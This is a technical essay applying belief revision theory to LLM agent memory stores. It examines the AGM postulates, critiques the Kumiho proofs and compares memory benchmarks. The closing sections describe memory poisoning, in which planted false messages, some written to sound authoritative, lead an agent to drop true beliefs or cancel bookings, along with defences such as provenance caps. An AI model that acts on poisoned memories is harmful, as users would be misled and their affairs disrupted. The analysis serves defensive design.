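Now Ana mentions that she drives to work. Under natural revision, the two situations with a car are still tied, so the agent forgets the move and no longer has a belief about where she works. With the tie broken, it still believes that she works in Porto. In *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, Booth and Meyer (2011) argue that Darwiche and Pearl's own reasoning supports a stricter class of methods, which excludes natural revision because its methods never completely ignore the second most recent piece of news.

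Shapiro observed that Boutilier's postulates amount to chronological backtracking, which undoes the latest step first. Truth maintenance was meant to replace this method. Even the stricter methods don't settle how far a change should spread. Rohit Parikh proposed that a revision should leave beliefs on unrelated subjects alone, but according to *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision*, this requirement conflicts with Darwiche and Pearl's postulates.

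The choice of method depends largely on how firmly the agent should hold its newest belief. Natural revision makes the newest belief the easiest to lose. What Almeida and Casals call moderate revision ranks every situation that fits the new information above every situation that doesn't, so the latest message always takes priority. Radical revision permanently rules out the situations that don't fit, so an agent that used it for P could never accept that Ana had moved again. None of these suits messages of varying reliability. A method by Eduardo Fermé and Rott, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, comes closer. It accepts a new belief at least as firmly as a chosen older one, so the agent could hold a manager's remark as firmly as earlier remarks from that manager.

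An agent can also compute the ordering when needed instead of storing it, if it keeps the date, source and history of each record. The designer can then change the ranking rule later without losing anything. Letta's version history and Mem0's superseded records already preserve part of this information.

### What the choice costs to compute

The number of remainders can grow very fast. If ten separate kernels contain three records each, there are 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, ways to break them by removing one record from each. Nebel showed that, for bases with tied priorities or none, deciding whether a given sentence still holds after a revision is Π<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>-complete. That is one level above the NP-complete problems, which computer scientists already regard as intractable in the worst case. Even with a fast test for consistency, the problem would remain difficult because the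 program would still have to consider all the remainders. Adding priorities does not make the problem harder.

Revision becomes much easier when every record has its own priority. The procedure that goes down the list in priority order needs at most one consistency test per record, and its results satisfy all the AGM postulates, including those about conjunctions. If the sentences are Horn clauses, which cover rules with any number of conditions and a single conclusion, each test is fast, and so is the whole revision. The rules about Ana have this form, and so does "Ana does not work at both offices". Nebel also showed that entrenchment over all sentences can need an exponentially large amount of preference information. According to Doyle, updating a JTMS without out-lists takes time that is at worst cubic in the number of beliefs.

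These results assume that a program can test consistency by logic. When records are in ordinary text, each test may need a model call, and going through 10,000 records one at a time would take far too many calls. Recorded justifications reduce the work because only members of the kernels are candidates for removal. The program can remove the lowest-ranked member of each kernel, then check whether overlap between kernels made one of the removals unnecessary.

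### Where an agent's ordering could come from

Doyle says one belief might be more entrenched than another if it is more specific, more recent, longer held, more probable, or from a more authoritative source. Preferring recent beliefs conflicts with preferring long-held ones. The other properties often don't settle the choice, since a source may not address the question and nobody knows the probability of most records.

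Recency works for facts that change, such as Ana's office. It is a poor guide for stable facts, because a record that has survived many conversations deserves more trust than a remark made yesterday. Recency also can't rank a rule that the model learned in training, because the rule was never stored and so has no date.

Ranking by source is easier to apply. SNePSwD, a successor to Martins and Shapiro's SNeBR, let the user say which assertions mattered more and used that ordering to choose culprits automatically. Shapiro reports that one researcher sorted assertions into categories and ranked the categories, which he thought much easier than ranking individual assertions. A designer could rank tool results first, then the user's statements, then third parties' messages, and the model's guesses last. But the order should depend on the subject, because Ana's own statement is better evidence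 than a calendar entry of whether she intends to take her leave.

An agent that records dependencies could also drop the suspect whose removal takes the fewest other beliefs with it. Shapiro derives this criterion from AGM's principle of minimal change, and in 1998 he knew of no truth maintenance system that used it. The dependents are easy to count, but their number doesn't show which belief is wrong. Notes about Ana's commute, desk and colleagues may all rest on A, while only C rests on B. The agent would then keep A and drop B, even if A was out of date. Each inference the agent saved from a mistaken record would also make that record harder to remove. The number of dependents is better used to decide when a conflict is important enough to raise with the user.

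The same objection applies to any ordering of beliefs by usefulness, which is how Gärdenfors originally described entrenchment. An agent that books flights needs to know which record is most likely to be false, and a false record can be very useful for drawing conclusions.

Doyle and Michael Wellman showed that combining the criteria has the same structure as combining voters' preferences, for which Arrow's theorem rules out any method that meets a few modest conditions. One of these is that no single voter always prevails. A designer can give up that condition by ranking records by source first and using recency only to break ties. Letting one criterion always prevail is not objectionable as it would be with a voter, but this policy will sometimes prefer an old statement from a good source to a correct new one from a worse source.

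A language model could make the choice from the content of the records. Unlike the other criteria, it may recognise the manager's message as a request to come in and see that the rule about closures has an exception, which no date or source label would reveal. But separate model calls may rank the same records differently, or rank A above B, B above D and D above A, in which case no consistent ordering exists. The model can also choose only among the suspects the system gives it. Code could reasonably find the kernels and apply the fixed ranking, leaving the model to judge cases where the ranking produces a tie or would remove something on which an irreversible action depends. The store should record the model's decision and its reason, as it would any other inference, so that the agent can reopen the question if Ana later says she never agreed to work that day.

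## What the revision postulates guarantee in a working memory

Kumiho, a memory system that keeps an agent's records in a graph database, comes with proofs that it satisfies most of the AGM postulates. Young Bin Park published them in *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* in March 2026, and other researchers have accepted them. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes the system's operations as "proven" to satisfy the postulates, and *Closing the Feedback Loop* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites Kumiho as evidence that such guarantees are feasible for agent memory. The paper was still a preprint when another survey, *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), cited it in September. Several of the proofs fail on examination, and those that hold leave the hardest decisions to a language model.

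### Versions, tags and edges

Kumiho creates an item for each subject, such as "ana-office", and stores what the agent learns about it as a series of versions. Park calls them revisions, but "version" avoids confusion with the AGM operation. The system never changes a version after writing it. Tags are movable labels that point to versions, and the "current" tag marks the version the agent now believes. The belief base consists of the contents of all tagged versions.

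To revise the belief base when P arrives, Kumiho writes a second version of "ana-office", links it to the first with a "supersedes" edge, and moves the "current" tag to the new version. A stays in the database but is no longer in the belief base. To contract by a sentence, Kumiho removes the tags from every version that contains it, and can also mark the item as deprecated, which hides it from ordinary searches. Because Kumiho deletes nothing, an operator can look up what the agent believed on a given date, or undo a mistaken change by moving the tag back.

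The graph can also hold "depends on" edges, for example from C to A. An impact analysis follows these edges and lists the records that may need attention, but it never changes the belief base. After Ana's move, C and E would remain current beliefs until the agent decided otherwise.

Park claims to prove success, inclusion, vacuity, consistency and extensionality, and also claims relevance and core-retainment, which the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed for belief bases. Park rejects recovery and leaves open the two postulates about conjunctions because they would require an entrenchment ordering. The running system passed all 49 scenarios in an automated suite that tested the seven claimed postulates.

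### Facts that cannot conflict

In Park's logic, each stored fact consists of an item, a field and a piece of text. Any two different facts are independent, so neither can imply or contradict the other. Park's main example starts with two facts about a user's taste in design:

- *w*: the colour preference is "warm tones"
- *e*: the palette is "earth-tone palette"

The user then says that they now prefer cool tones (*c*). Kumiho replaces *w*, so if *S* is the belief base,

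*S* = {*w*, *e*} and *S* ∗ *c* = {*c*, *e*}.

A person would see a conflict between *w* and *c*, but the logic doesn't, so the consistency postulate is trivial. A base that contained *w*, *c* and *e* together would also be consistent.

Vacuity, however, fails. The news contradicts none of the old beliefs, so *S* ∗ *c* should still contain *w*, but it doesn't. Park's proof assumes that without a contradiction "no tag needs redirection", but revision as defined moves the tag every time.

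As *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) points out, inclusion and vacuity together reduce revision to plain expansion whenever new information is consistent with the old beliefs. In Park's logic, a new fact is always consistent with the stored ones, so a memory that satisfied both postulates would never replace a fact.

Park could reply that the agent, not the logic, decides whether two preferences conflict. Replacing *w* would then be compatible with vacuity. But consistency would no longer be automatic, because it would depend on the agent finding every record that conflicts with *c*. This defence of vacuity is incompatible with the proof of consistency, which assumes that facts can't conflict.

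The same gap breaks the Levi identity, which Park also claims holds. To revise by *c* in two steps, Kumiho would first contract by "not *c*" and then add *c*. No version contains "not *c*", so the contraction removes nothing, and adding *c* gives {*w*, *c*, *e*} instead of {*c*, *e*}.

### Several facts in one record

Suppose the writer has stored A and D in a single version, as a note that Ana works at the Lisbon office and has booked leave for 13 June. If the agent contracts by A, Kumiho removes the tag from the whole version, which also removes D, so C loses both its justifications.

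Revision carries a similar risk. By default, a new version replaces everything in the old one, so the writer has to copy D into the new version when it records the move to Porto. If the writer rewords D, the revision breaks inclusion, because the reworded sentence counts as a new fact in the logic.

Core-retainment should rule out losing D, the belief about Ana's leave, when the agent gives up A, the belief about where she works. Under this postulate, an agent that gives up φ may drop another belief ψ only if some set of its old beliefs does not imply φ by itself but does once ψ is added. No such set exists for A and D, because Ana's leave does not help to show where she works.

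Park's proof has two cases. If ψ is φ itself, the condition holds. In the second case, ψ only shares a version with φ. Park concedes that adding ψ back "does not logically entail" φ, but argues that being stored in the same version connects them closely enough. The postulate requires implication, so the proof fails. The proof of relevance fails in the same way. As Park writes them, the two postulates are the same condition. Hansson's relevance is stricter because it also requires the set to include every belief that survived the contraction.

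This also changes what Park's rejection of recovery means. In Park's example, a version holds three facts, the agent gives up one, and adding it back does not restore the other two. Park presents this as a principled choice, since the old version remains in the archive. But recovery fails here only because Kumiho dropped two unrelated facts, which core-retainment forbids. Park is right that belief bases in general can satisfy core-retainment without recovery. For a base of independent facts, though, contraction by a single fact satisfies either postulate only if it removes no other fact, so Kumiho can't satisfy one and violate the other.

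Contraction can also remove too little. Suppose an agent has stored in separate records that Ana works in Lisbon (A) and that the Lisbon office is closed on 13 June (B), which together imply C. If the agent contracts by C, Kumiho looks for versions that contain C and leaves A and B alone. Park accepts this because working out everything that follows from the store would be too slow. The problem doesn't appear in the formal logic, because its belief base contains only independent facts and no rule that leads from A and B to C. But a language model can make that inference itself, so it can conclude C again the next time it reads A and B.

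### What survives with one fact per record

Kumiho lets a designer store a single fact in each item. Contraction by that fact then removes nothing else, so relevance and core-retainment hold again, even in Hansson's stricter form, and so does recovery. This works only if the topics and keywords that Kumiho attaches to each version don't count as beliefs, because otherwise every record would still hold several.

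Vacuity needs a further change, such as a rule that an item has only one value at a time. This rule makes "not both *w* and *c*" a fixed background premise. Park's language can already express this premise, which needs only "not" and "and", although Park writes that the logic can't express limits of this kind. Park also warns that richer logics may be subject to a 2005 result by Giorgos Flouris and others, who showed that the description logics behind many web ontologies can't satisfy the AGM postulates. But propositional logic with some fixed premises still meets AGM's requirements. With the rule added, consistency is no longer trivial, and holds because the new value replaces the old one.

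Finally, the belief base should include only versions tagged "current". Park's definition includes versions with any tag. In one of the paper's examples, the first version of a decision keeps the tag "initial", so the agent formally believes both the first decision and the latest one.

The table shows what holds when the agent adds or gives up a single fact.

| Postulate | Several facts per item | One fact per item | One fact per item, and only one value at a time |
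|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Inclusion | Holds if unchanged facts keep their wording | Holds | Holds |
| Vacuity | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Consistency | Holds trivially | Holds trivially | Holds |
| Extensionality | Holds trivially | Holds trivially | Holds trivially |
| Relevance and core-retainment | Fail | Hold | Hold |
| Recovery | Fails | Holds | Holds |

The repaired belief base amounts to a table with one value in each cell, where a new value replaces the old one. An ordinary spreadsheet would satisfy the same postulates. Kumiho's history and dependency edges are more useful than such a table, but the postulates don't cover them.

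Cui and colleagues make a related mistake about archiving. Their agent learns forecasting rules from market results and deactivates bad rules instead of deleting them. They cite the relevance and core-retainment postulates to support this, but these concern which beliefs an agent stops holding and apply equally whether or not it keeps a copy of the discarded ones.

Passing the 49 tests does not make up for the flaws in the proofs. The tests for vacuity presumably used facts about different items, where Kumiho replaces nothing. Those for core-retainment probably used records that held one fact each. Passing such tests shows that the software does what its designer intended in those cases.

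### When two records say the same thing

Kumiho's revision operation starts after somebody has chosen the item to revise. Park leaves this choice to the agent, which titles and summarizes each new memory as its prompt instructs. Suppose the agent files P under a new item, "ana-workplace", while A remains under "ana-office". The agent now believes that Ana works in both cities, but it has violated none of the postulates, even in the repaired version. If P were about a different Ana and the agent filed it under "ana-office", the agent would lose a true belief, again without violating any postulate.

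Extensionality requires equivalent inputs to have the same effect, however they are worded. But in Park's logic two facts are equivalent only if they are identical, so the postulate guarantees only that identical inputs have identical effects. Park acknowledges that the agent may record the same preference in different ways and that the proofs can't prevent this. One of the tests used two items named "color" and "colour". A user would regard them as a single preference, but they are unrelated items in the graph.

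Comparing exact words is therefore too strict, but asking a language model whether two texts agree can be far too lenient. Graders of memory benchmarks face the same problem when they compare an answer with a reference. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) graded the same answers both ways. They scored 32.5 out of 100 on shared words, while GPT-4o-mini accepted about 60% of them. In *We audited LoCoMo*, Penfield Labs found that a model judge accepted up to 63% of deliberately wrong answers. Memory writers use different prompts and often better models, so they probably make fewer mistakes, but a writer that was similarly lenient would merge records that should stay separate.

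Conflict is harder to detect than sameness because it can involve more than two records. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a gate that checks each new memory against established core facts using natural language inference, in which a model judges whether one text implies or contradicts another. If this check compares texts in pairs, it will miss the conflict among A, B and the manager's message that Ana will be at work on 13 June, since no two of them contradict each other. When the gate does find a contradiction, it rejects the new memory, which is the reverse of what the success postulate requires. If A were a core fact, the agent could never learn that Ana had moved.

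Singh's own system, Nous, makes some conflicts explicit. A model breaks each conversation into entities, attributes and values, such as Ana, office and Porto. Nous then spreads a total probability of 1 over the possible values of an attribute, so a higher probability for Porto leaves less for Lisbon. This builds in the rule that Kumiho lacks. The rule fails for attributes with several true values, such as the places Ana has visited, so for these Nous also uses its log of past changes.

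Nous decides whether two names refer to the same person by comparing their probabilities for every attribute they share and adding up the differences. Two colleagues with the same employer and office could look like one person, and records of Ana from before and after her move could look like two people. Because the measure is a sum, it also tends to be low for people the store knows little about.

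A designer can narrow the task by giving the model a fixed list of attributes, each marked as having one value or several. The model would then only have to choose the person and the attribute. Ordinary code could look up the stored value, such as Ana's current office, directly instead of relying on a similarity search, and then replace it or add to it depending on how the attribute is marked. The model may still choose wrongly, so the store should log each choice with the message it came from so that bad matches can be found and undone.

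Even a correct match doesn't guarantee that the reader receives the right belief. In February 2026, a user told Kumiho's agent that their favourite colour was blue and, two days later, that it was black. Kumiho found the existing item, wrote a second version and moved the tag correctly. A later search for "favorite color" still returned both versions, and ranked blue (4.70) above black (3.27). The agent had to rely on an instruction to prefer the newer memory. Park proves the postulates for the whole belief base and notes that they don't cover how search results are ranked. Filtering out superseded versions by default would have prevented this.

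### What the benchmark scores owe to revision

On LoCoMo, Kumiho scored 0.447 out of 1 for overlap with the reference answers, compared with about 0.40 for Mem0. Park took the competitors' scores from published evaluations instead of rerunning their systems. Kumiho's overall score of 0.565 also includes questions about things that never came up in the conversation, which a system should decline to answer. Kumiho declined 97.5% of them, which Park attributes to its belief revision design, because the graph contains only what people said. Any faithful record of the conversation has that property. The test graded these questions by checking for phrases of refusal, so a system that refused every question would have scored 100% on them.

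The more striking result comes from LoCoMo-Plus, which tests whether an agent can connect a remark to an earlier one that uses different words. In one case, a user who has given up sugar later mentions enjoying new desserts. Kumiho gave an acceptable answer in 93.3% of 401 cases, and the best published competitor in 45.7%. Park reports that the benchmark's creators reran the test and got a result in the mid-80s. Language models helped write the cases, and Park suspects this favours GPT models, which Kumiho used throughout.

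Most of this success appears to come from retrieval. When Kumiho stores a conversation, a model also describes three to five imagined future situations in which the memory would matter, and Kumiho adds these descriptions to its search index. If someone mentions a bad reaction to milk, for example, one description might show them reading a restaurant menu carefully. A second step extracts events and their consequences. Without these additions and a filter for irrelevant versions, Kumiho scored 61.6% on a smaller set of 200 cases. Adding them raised the score for memories more than six months old from 37.5% to 84.4%.

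Imagined situations might also help with Ana's move. If the writer indexed C under a situation in which Ana changes offices, a search prompted by P would be much more likely to find C. This would be weaker than a dependency edge, because the writer would have to anticipate the right kind of change.

Park reports no experiment that measures how much revision contributed to these scores, and acknowledges that LoCoMo doesn't require a system to detect contradictions or replace old beliefs. Of the 27 failures on LoCoMo-Plus, six occurred because the search found nothing relevant and 21 because the model misused a memory it had received. Park plans to rerun the benchmark with different combinations of the additions, but none of the four planned versions switches revision off.

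Singh did run such a comparison with Nous. On three LoCoMo conversations, replacing its probability updates with a rule that the latest value always wins did not reduce accuracy. Singh also built a test from contradictory and outdated statements whose wording indicated how reliable each one was. On that test, Nous scored 100, a language model that read the raw memories scored 90, and the latest-value rule scored 67.

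## Telling a changed world from a corrected mistake, and a report from a falsehood

Once the writer has matched P to the record of Ana's office, it still has to work out what P implies about the past, because "Ana works at the Porto office" fits two cases. If Ana has moved, A was true until recently and becomes part of her history. Anything the agent did in March because of A, such as sending her travel expenses to the Lisbon office, was right at the time. If Ana has always worked in Porto and the agent misread an email, A was never true, and the March expenses went to the wrong office.

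### Update and revision

In the early 1990s, Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon argued that these cases need different operations. Revision corrects beliefs about a world that has not changed, while update changes beliefs to reflect a change in the world. In *Relevance in Belief Update*, Aravanis (2021) restates their postulates in AGM's notation, writing K ⋄ φ for the result of updating K by φ. The closure, success and extensionality postulates carry over from revision, and the table lists the other six.

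| Postulate for update | In words |
|---|---|
| If φ ∈ K, then K ⋄ φ = K | Old news changes nothing. |
| K ⋄ φ is contradictory exactly when K or φ is | Update neither creates contradictions nor repairs them. |
| K ⋄ (φ ∧ ψ) ⊆ (K ⋄ φ) + ψ | Updating by two sentences together yields nothing beyond updating by one and adding the other. |
| If ψ ∈ K ⋄ φ and φ ∈ K ⋄ ψ, then K ⋄ φ = K ⋄ ψ | If each change brings the other with it, the results are the same. |
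| If K settles every question, K ⋄ (φ ∨ ψ) ⊆ Cn((K ⋄ φ) ∪ (K ⋄ ψ)) | Updating by "φ or ψ" yields nothing beyond the two separate results combined. |
| K ⋄ φ = ⋂ Cn(w) ⋄ φ, for every situation w that a consistent K allows | The agent updates each possible situation separately and believes what the results share. |

Update lacks the vacuity postulate, so it can remove beliefs that the new information does not contradict. It must also update each possible situation separately, which revision does not require, and this can lead to a different answer from revision's.

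Suppose the agent knows that Ana has a seat on exactly one of two flights on 13 June, but not whether it is the morning or the evening one. It then learns that she has no seat on the morning flight. Under revision, the agent adds this to its beliefs, since it is compatible with them, and concludes that she has the evening seat. Under update, either Ana had the morning seat and now has none, or she had the evening seat and still has it, so the agent can conclude only that she has no morning seat. Katsuno and Mendelzon's example, in which a robot puts a book on the floor, has the same structure.

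Which answer is right depends on how the agent found out. The table assumes that the airline does not rebook anyone.

| Message | Revision | Update | Correct conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The morning flight's passenger list does not include Ana. | Evening seat | Evening seat or none | Evening seat |
| The airline has cancelled the morning flight. | Evening seat | Evening seat or none | Evening seat or none |
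| The airline has cancelled Ana's seat on the morning flight. | Evening seat | Evening seat or none | No seat |

Neither operation handles the cancelled seat correctly, although the message reports a change. The message also reveals that Ana had the morning seat, and so never had the evening one. Update cannot use this clue because it cannot rule out any situation that was possible before. Lang makes this objection with a similar example in *Belief Update Revisited* and concludes that update describes the effects of an action, not an observation. Updating on a sentence is like telling a robot to make that sentence true, whatever it finds, without reporting back.

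That makes update less useful to an agent, which learns most things from messages. Update suits the agent's own actions, such as cancelling a booking without checking what was there. For everything else, the agent can use revision, which Lang shows can handle a changing world if each sentence includes a time. The store would record that Ana had exactly one seat on Monday and that people keep their seats unless something happens. When the agent learns that on Tuesday she lost the morning seat, it can infer that she had no evening seat on Monday and therefore has none now.

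Aravanis proved that, even for actions, an operator can satisfy all the postulates and still give the same odd results as revision. In this example, the agent would conclude from the morning flight's cancellation that Ana is on the evening one. Aravanis's remedy is to forbid an update from altering anything unrelated to the news. But if the airline does rebook its passengers, the odd conclusion is correct, so the agent needs knowledge of how airlines behave. A language model often contains this kind of knowledge, which the older programs lacked.

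### When a fact held and when the agent learned it

Databases with two timelines apply Lang's idea. Valid time is the period in which a fact was true in the world, and recording time is the period in which the system accepted it. Suppose Ana said on 10 January that she had started in Lisbon on 1 January, and the agent receives P on 20 May.

| What happened | Record | Held in the world | Accepted by the agent |
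|---|---|---|---|
| Ana moved on 1 May | A | from 1 January | 10 January to 20 May |
| | A | 1 January to 1 May | from 20 May |
| | P | from 1 May | from 20 May |
| Ana was always in Porto | A | from 1 January | 10 January to 20 May |
| | P | from 1 January | from 20 May |

If someone now asks where Ana worked in March, the agent should answer Lisbon if the world has changed since then and Porto if the agent has corrected a mistake. If someone asks what the agent believed in March, the answer is Lisbon in both cases. According to *post-graph-rag* (2026), a system needs the second kind of answer to explain a decision it made on the evidence it had at the time. A single timeline shows only that the agent accepted A and later stopped. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) points out that such a timeline cannot distinguish a change in the world from a correction.

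The dates also determine whether the agent should keep C. If P arrives on 20 May but gives 1 July as the date Ana will move, A still holds on 13 June. C then stands even without D, and an agent that replaced A with P would wrongly withdraw C.

Graphiti, the engine behind the memory service Zep, stores both timelines. It gives each fact four timestamps, which record when the fact began and ceased to hold, and when the system created and invalidated it (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025, *Zep*). A model uses the time of the message to work out dates from phrases such as "two weeks ago". Another model call compares each new fact with related ones. If two facts contradict each other and their periods overlap, Graphiti always gives priority to the newer information and records that the old fact ceased to hold when the new one began.

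This rule is right for a move. It can also handle a correction, provided the message says that Ana has been in Porto since January, because A's period then has zero length. But a message that says only "Ana works at the Porto office" gives no starting date. If the model uses the date of the message instead, Graphiti will record that Ana worked in Lisbon until 20 May, so nobody will reopen the March expenses.

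*LEDGER* (2026) simplifies the scheme by assuming that a fact begins to hold when the memory records it. If a move on 1 May were recorded on 20 May, the system would date the move to 20 May and send expenses from the weeks between to the wrong office. Overwriting A loses far more, because the agent can then no longer say where Ana worked in March, explain why it sent her expenses to Lisbon, or restore A if P turns out to be wrong.

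When two facts conflict, *TOKI* (Wang, 2026) keeps the losing one in an audit row that ordinary searches skip, along with the rule that decided the conflict. If a language model acted as judge, it also logs the model's verdict, because a second call might return a different one. Wang compared eight systems and found that all those using a model as judge, except *TOKI*, could lose the overwritten fact, reach a different verdict when asked again, or corrupt their confidence scores when two changes coincided.

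Good timestamps do not guarantee good answers. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) found that, on a hard 385-case test of forgetting, Graphiti passed 24% of the cases involving temporal qualifiers, its best category, and 13% of those in which new wording replaced an old fact. These scores are low partly because the test penalises Graphiti for returning rewritten facts instead of the original text. On FALLOUT, the timestamps helped little because a revoked key does not contradict any of the stored verdicts.

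### Deciding which kind of news it is

The writer has to infer from the message whether the world has changed. The subject of the message helps, since people change offices but not birthplaces. *MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems on this difference, using 12 simulated users with about 52 sessions each. Some later statements reported real changes, such as a new home. Others contradicted a fixed fact, such as a birthplace, and the benchmark counted them as false. The benchmark also included preferences that held only under certain conditions, such as coffee in the morning and milk in the evening. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

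| System | Real change | False contradiction | Conditional preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 36.0 | 26.4 | 71.2 |
| LangMem | 49.7 | 19.4 | 15.6 |
| Letta | 39.6 | 22.2 | 84.4 |
| MemOS | 37.9 | 43.8 | 84.5 |
| Mem0 | 12.2 | 19.4 | 76.7 |
| Memobase | 40.6 | 41.7 | 24.3 |

LangMem was the best at accepting changes and tied for worst at resisting false contradictions, as one would expect from a system that favours the latest statement. No system got even half of either group right. All six ran on a small model, GPT-5 mini, and larger models would probably do better. The false contradictions are also less clear-cut than the scoring implies, because a user who names a different birthplace may be correcting an earlier error. A birthplace can't change, so the agent can tell that one of the statements must be wrong, but not which one.

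Order of arrival is a poor guide too, because an agent may reread old material. Suppose the agent learns of the move, then opens a staff list from February that still places Ana in Lisbon. Yadav (2026), in *When Old Facts Return*, tested this with 130 changes drawn from software fixes. A memory that replaced each value with the latest one answered 98.5% of questions correctly. After it reread the old statements, its accuracy fell to 10.8%, well below the 53.1% of a plain search.

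Yadav then added a rule that a value, once retired, can't become current again just because it reappears. Accuracy recovered to 97.7% on the same cases that had exposed the problem. But if Ana moves back to Lisbon, the rule still records her as living in Porto. No rule based only on values and their order can tell a real return from an old report, since the agent observes Lisbon, Porto, Lisbon in both cases. The agent also needs to know where the last statement came from. Zep's website now lists separate times for when a source stated a fact and when the system took it in, which would date the staff list to February. If the last statement comes from an undated web page, the agent should leave the question open or ask Ana.

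Keeping history creates a smaller problem for the model that reads it. When Yadav included the old value in the context along with the new one, accuracy on questions about the present fell from 95.4% to 84.6%. The model had only 7 billion parameters, so a current one might handle both values correctly, but leaving history out has little downside unless the question is about the past.

### Exceptions that end

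Suppose Ana works from Porto from 9 to 13 June and then returns to Lisbon. Her trip does not make A a mistake or put it permanently out of date, and A should apply as before from 14 June. The Lisbon office is closed on 13 June, but Ana does not get the day off because she is working from Porto, so C needs D.

Graphiti's published rule would end A on 9 June, when P begins. P would end on 13 June, but the rule would not reopen A, so the store would then have no current office for Ana. A designer can avoid this by leaving A open, giving P an end date, and making the lookup return the narrower record while both apply. In a JTMS, the designer could put "Ana is temporarily at another office" in the out-list of the justification for inferring from A where Ana is today.

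Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LifeFuse-Mem*, call this kind of failure temporary overwrite. In their example, a user normally wants to confirm every external action but tells the agent to skip confirmations during one debugging session. An agent that stores this as a lasting preference will later act without permission. To measure the problem, they take the questions about permanent facts that a memory system answers correctly before a temporary instruction and calculate the share it still answers correctly afterwards. Their system reduces the loss, but in their tests it receives labels marking which information is temporary.

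Agents often miss implied time limits. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) gave ten models requests with such limits, such as reducing screen motion while the user edits a video. For 64% of these requests, the agent made no plan to undo the change. The memory writer should therefore check whether each new preference or location is temporary, and store the end date if there is one.

### Messages from strangers

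Update and revision both include the success postulate, so the agent believes whatever it is told. Bonanno (2024) notes in *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision* that accounts of both usually treat the information as entirely reliable. An agent that reads web pages and incoming email can't assume this. If a stranger writes that Ana has moved to Porto, an agent that follows the postulate gives up A and may cancel her flight.

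Attackers can exploit this through memory poisoning, in which they place false or harmful content where an agent will read and store it. A deceptive message normally affects one conversation, but once stored it can influence every later session, and the agent may treat it as something it already knew. The designer also has to decide who may change stored memories. *Always-On Agents* found that few studies of graph-based memory address who has authority to rewrite a relation.

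Storing the report separately from its content is a useful precaution. "An unknown sender wrote on 20 May that Ana works in Porto" is true whether or not she does. The content, P, can then have a justification with the report in its in-list and "this sender is unreliable" in its out-list. If the sender proves to be an impostor, a JTMS withdraws P and everything that rests on it. The agent still has to decide whether the report is enough reason to believe P before it knows whether the sender is reliable.

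Logicians have proposed several operations, together called non-prioritised revision, that drop the success postulate. David Makinson introduced screened revision in 1997, Eduardo Fermé and Sven Ove Hansson introduced selective revision in 1999, and Hansson, Fermé, John Cantwell and Marcelo Falappa introduced credibility-limited revision in 2001. In the table, K ∘ φ is the result of receiving φ.

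| Operation | Rule | If a stranger writes that Ana has moved to Porto and wants her flight cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Screened | If φ contradicts a protected core of beliefs, K ∘ φ = K. Otherwise the agent revises by φ and keeps the core. | The agent rejects the message if A is in the core. |
| Selective | K ∘ φ = K ∗ f(φ), where f(φ) is normally a weaker sentence that follows from φ. | The agent may accept the move but not the request. |
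| Credibility-limited | K ∘ φ = K ∗ φ if φ belongs to a set C of credible sentences. Otherwise K ∘ φ = K. | The agent accepts all of it or none. |

Screening suits a few facts that should almost never change, such as a rule that only Ana can authorise payments. It doesn't suit A, because people change offices, and an agent with A in its core would reject news of a change even from Ana. Selective revision works well on messages that mix a plausible claim with a suspicious one, but the designer has to supply f, which in practice is a model's judgment.

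Credibility-limited revision is closest to what an agent needs, but C is a set of sentences and does not depend on who says them. P is credible when Ana says it and much less so when a stranger does. The agent therefore needs a separate C for each kind of source, and perhaps for each subject, since an airline is a good source on flights and a poor one on Ana's job. Rejecting a message also leaves K unchanged. If five colleagues independently mention that Ana is in Porto, and none is credible enough alone, the agent rejects all five reports and loses their combined evidence. Storing the reports preserves this evidence. The agent can also postpone the decision, and one of Wang's rules in *TOKI* has it wait for a person to confirm.

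### Weighing reports by their reliability

Singh's Nous system assigns a probability to each possible value of an attribute, which lets weak evidence add up. Each report has a reliability *r* between 0 and 1. If there are *n* possible values, Nous multiplies the probability of the reported value by *r* and that of every other value by (1 − *r*)/(*n* − 1), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the agent gives Lisbon a probability of 0.9 and Porto 0.1. A report of Porto with reliability 0.95 raises Porto to about 0.68.

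This did not help on LoCoMo, where a model judge accepted 69.6% of the answers with the calculation and 72.5% with the latest-value rule. Few of its questions involve contradictory statements of differing quality, and the original system gave every report the same reliability. In a separate simulation, the calculation scored 67.1 with equal reliabilities, below the 73.5 of the latest-value rule, and 100 when the reliabilities reflected how trustworthy each source was.

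Singh then had a model estimate each statement's reliability from its wording. Statements written to sound confident averaged 0.95, and hedged ones averaged 0.23. The test had 60 short scenarios in five groups, and the table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each method named the current value.

| Scenario | Latest value | Most frequent value | Model reading every statement | Nous with reliability |
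|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable fact with noise | 42 | 100 | 75 | 100 |
| Conflict between reliable and unreliable statements | 25 | 0 | 83 | 100 |
| Change stated clearly | 100 | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Recent change | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| False statements confident, true ones hedged | 42 | 50 | 17 | 0 |

Nous helped only where statements conflicted and the confident ones were true. Singh built that link between confidence and truth into the first four groups. Where the false statements sounded confident, Nous failed every time. For a clear announcement that Ana has moved, the latest-value rule does just as well as Nous. In the noisy cases, the model that read everything came close to Nous, and a newer model might close the gap.

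An attacker can easily arrange that last condition. Singh wrote false claims in an authoritative style, and the extractor gave them an average reliability of 0.96. Nous therefore caps the estimate by the channel through which the claim arrived:

*r* = min(provenance, content).

With this cap, confident wording cannot raise a web page above the trust that the designer gives to web pages. In a simulation, four trusted reports established a fact, and an attacker then added false reports through a channel with a trust of 0.2. One false report defeated both the latest-value rule and the version that judged wording alone, and ten defeated a majority count. With the cap, even 50 false reports failed to displace the fact in any of the 400 trials.

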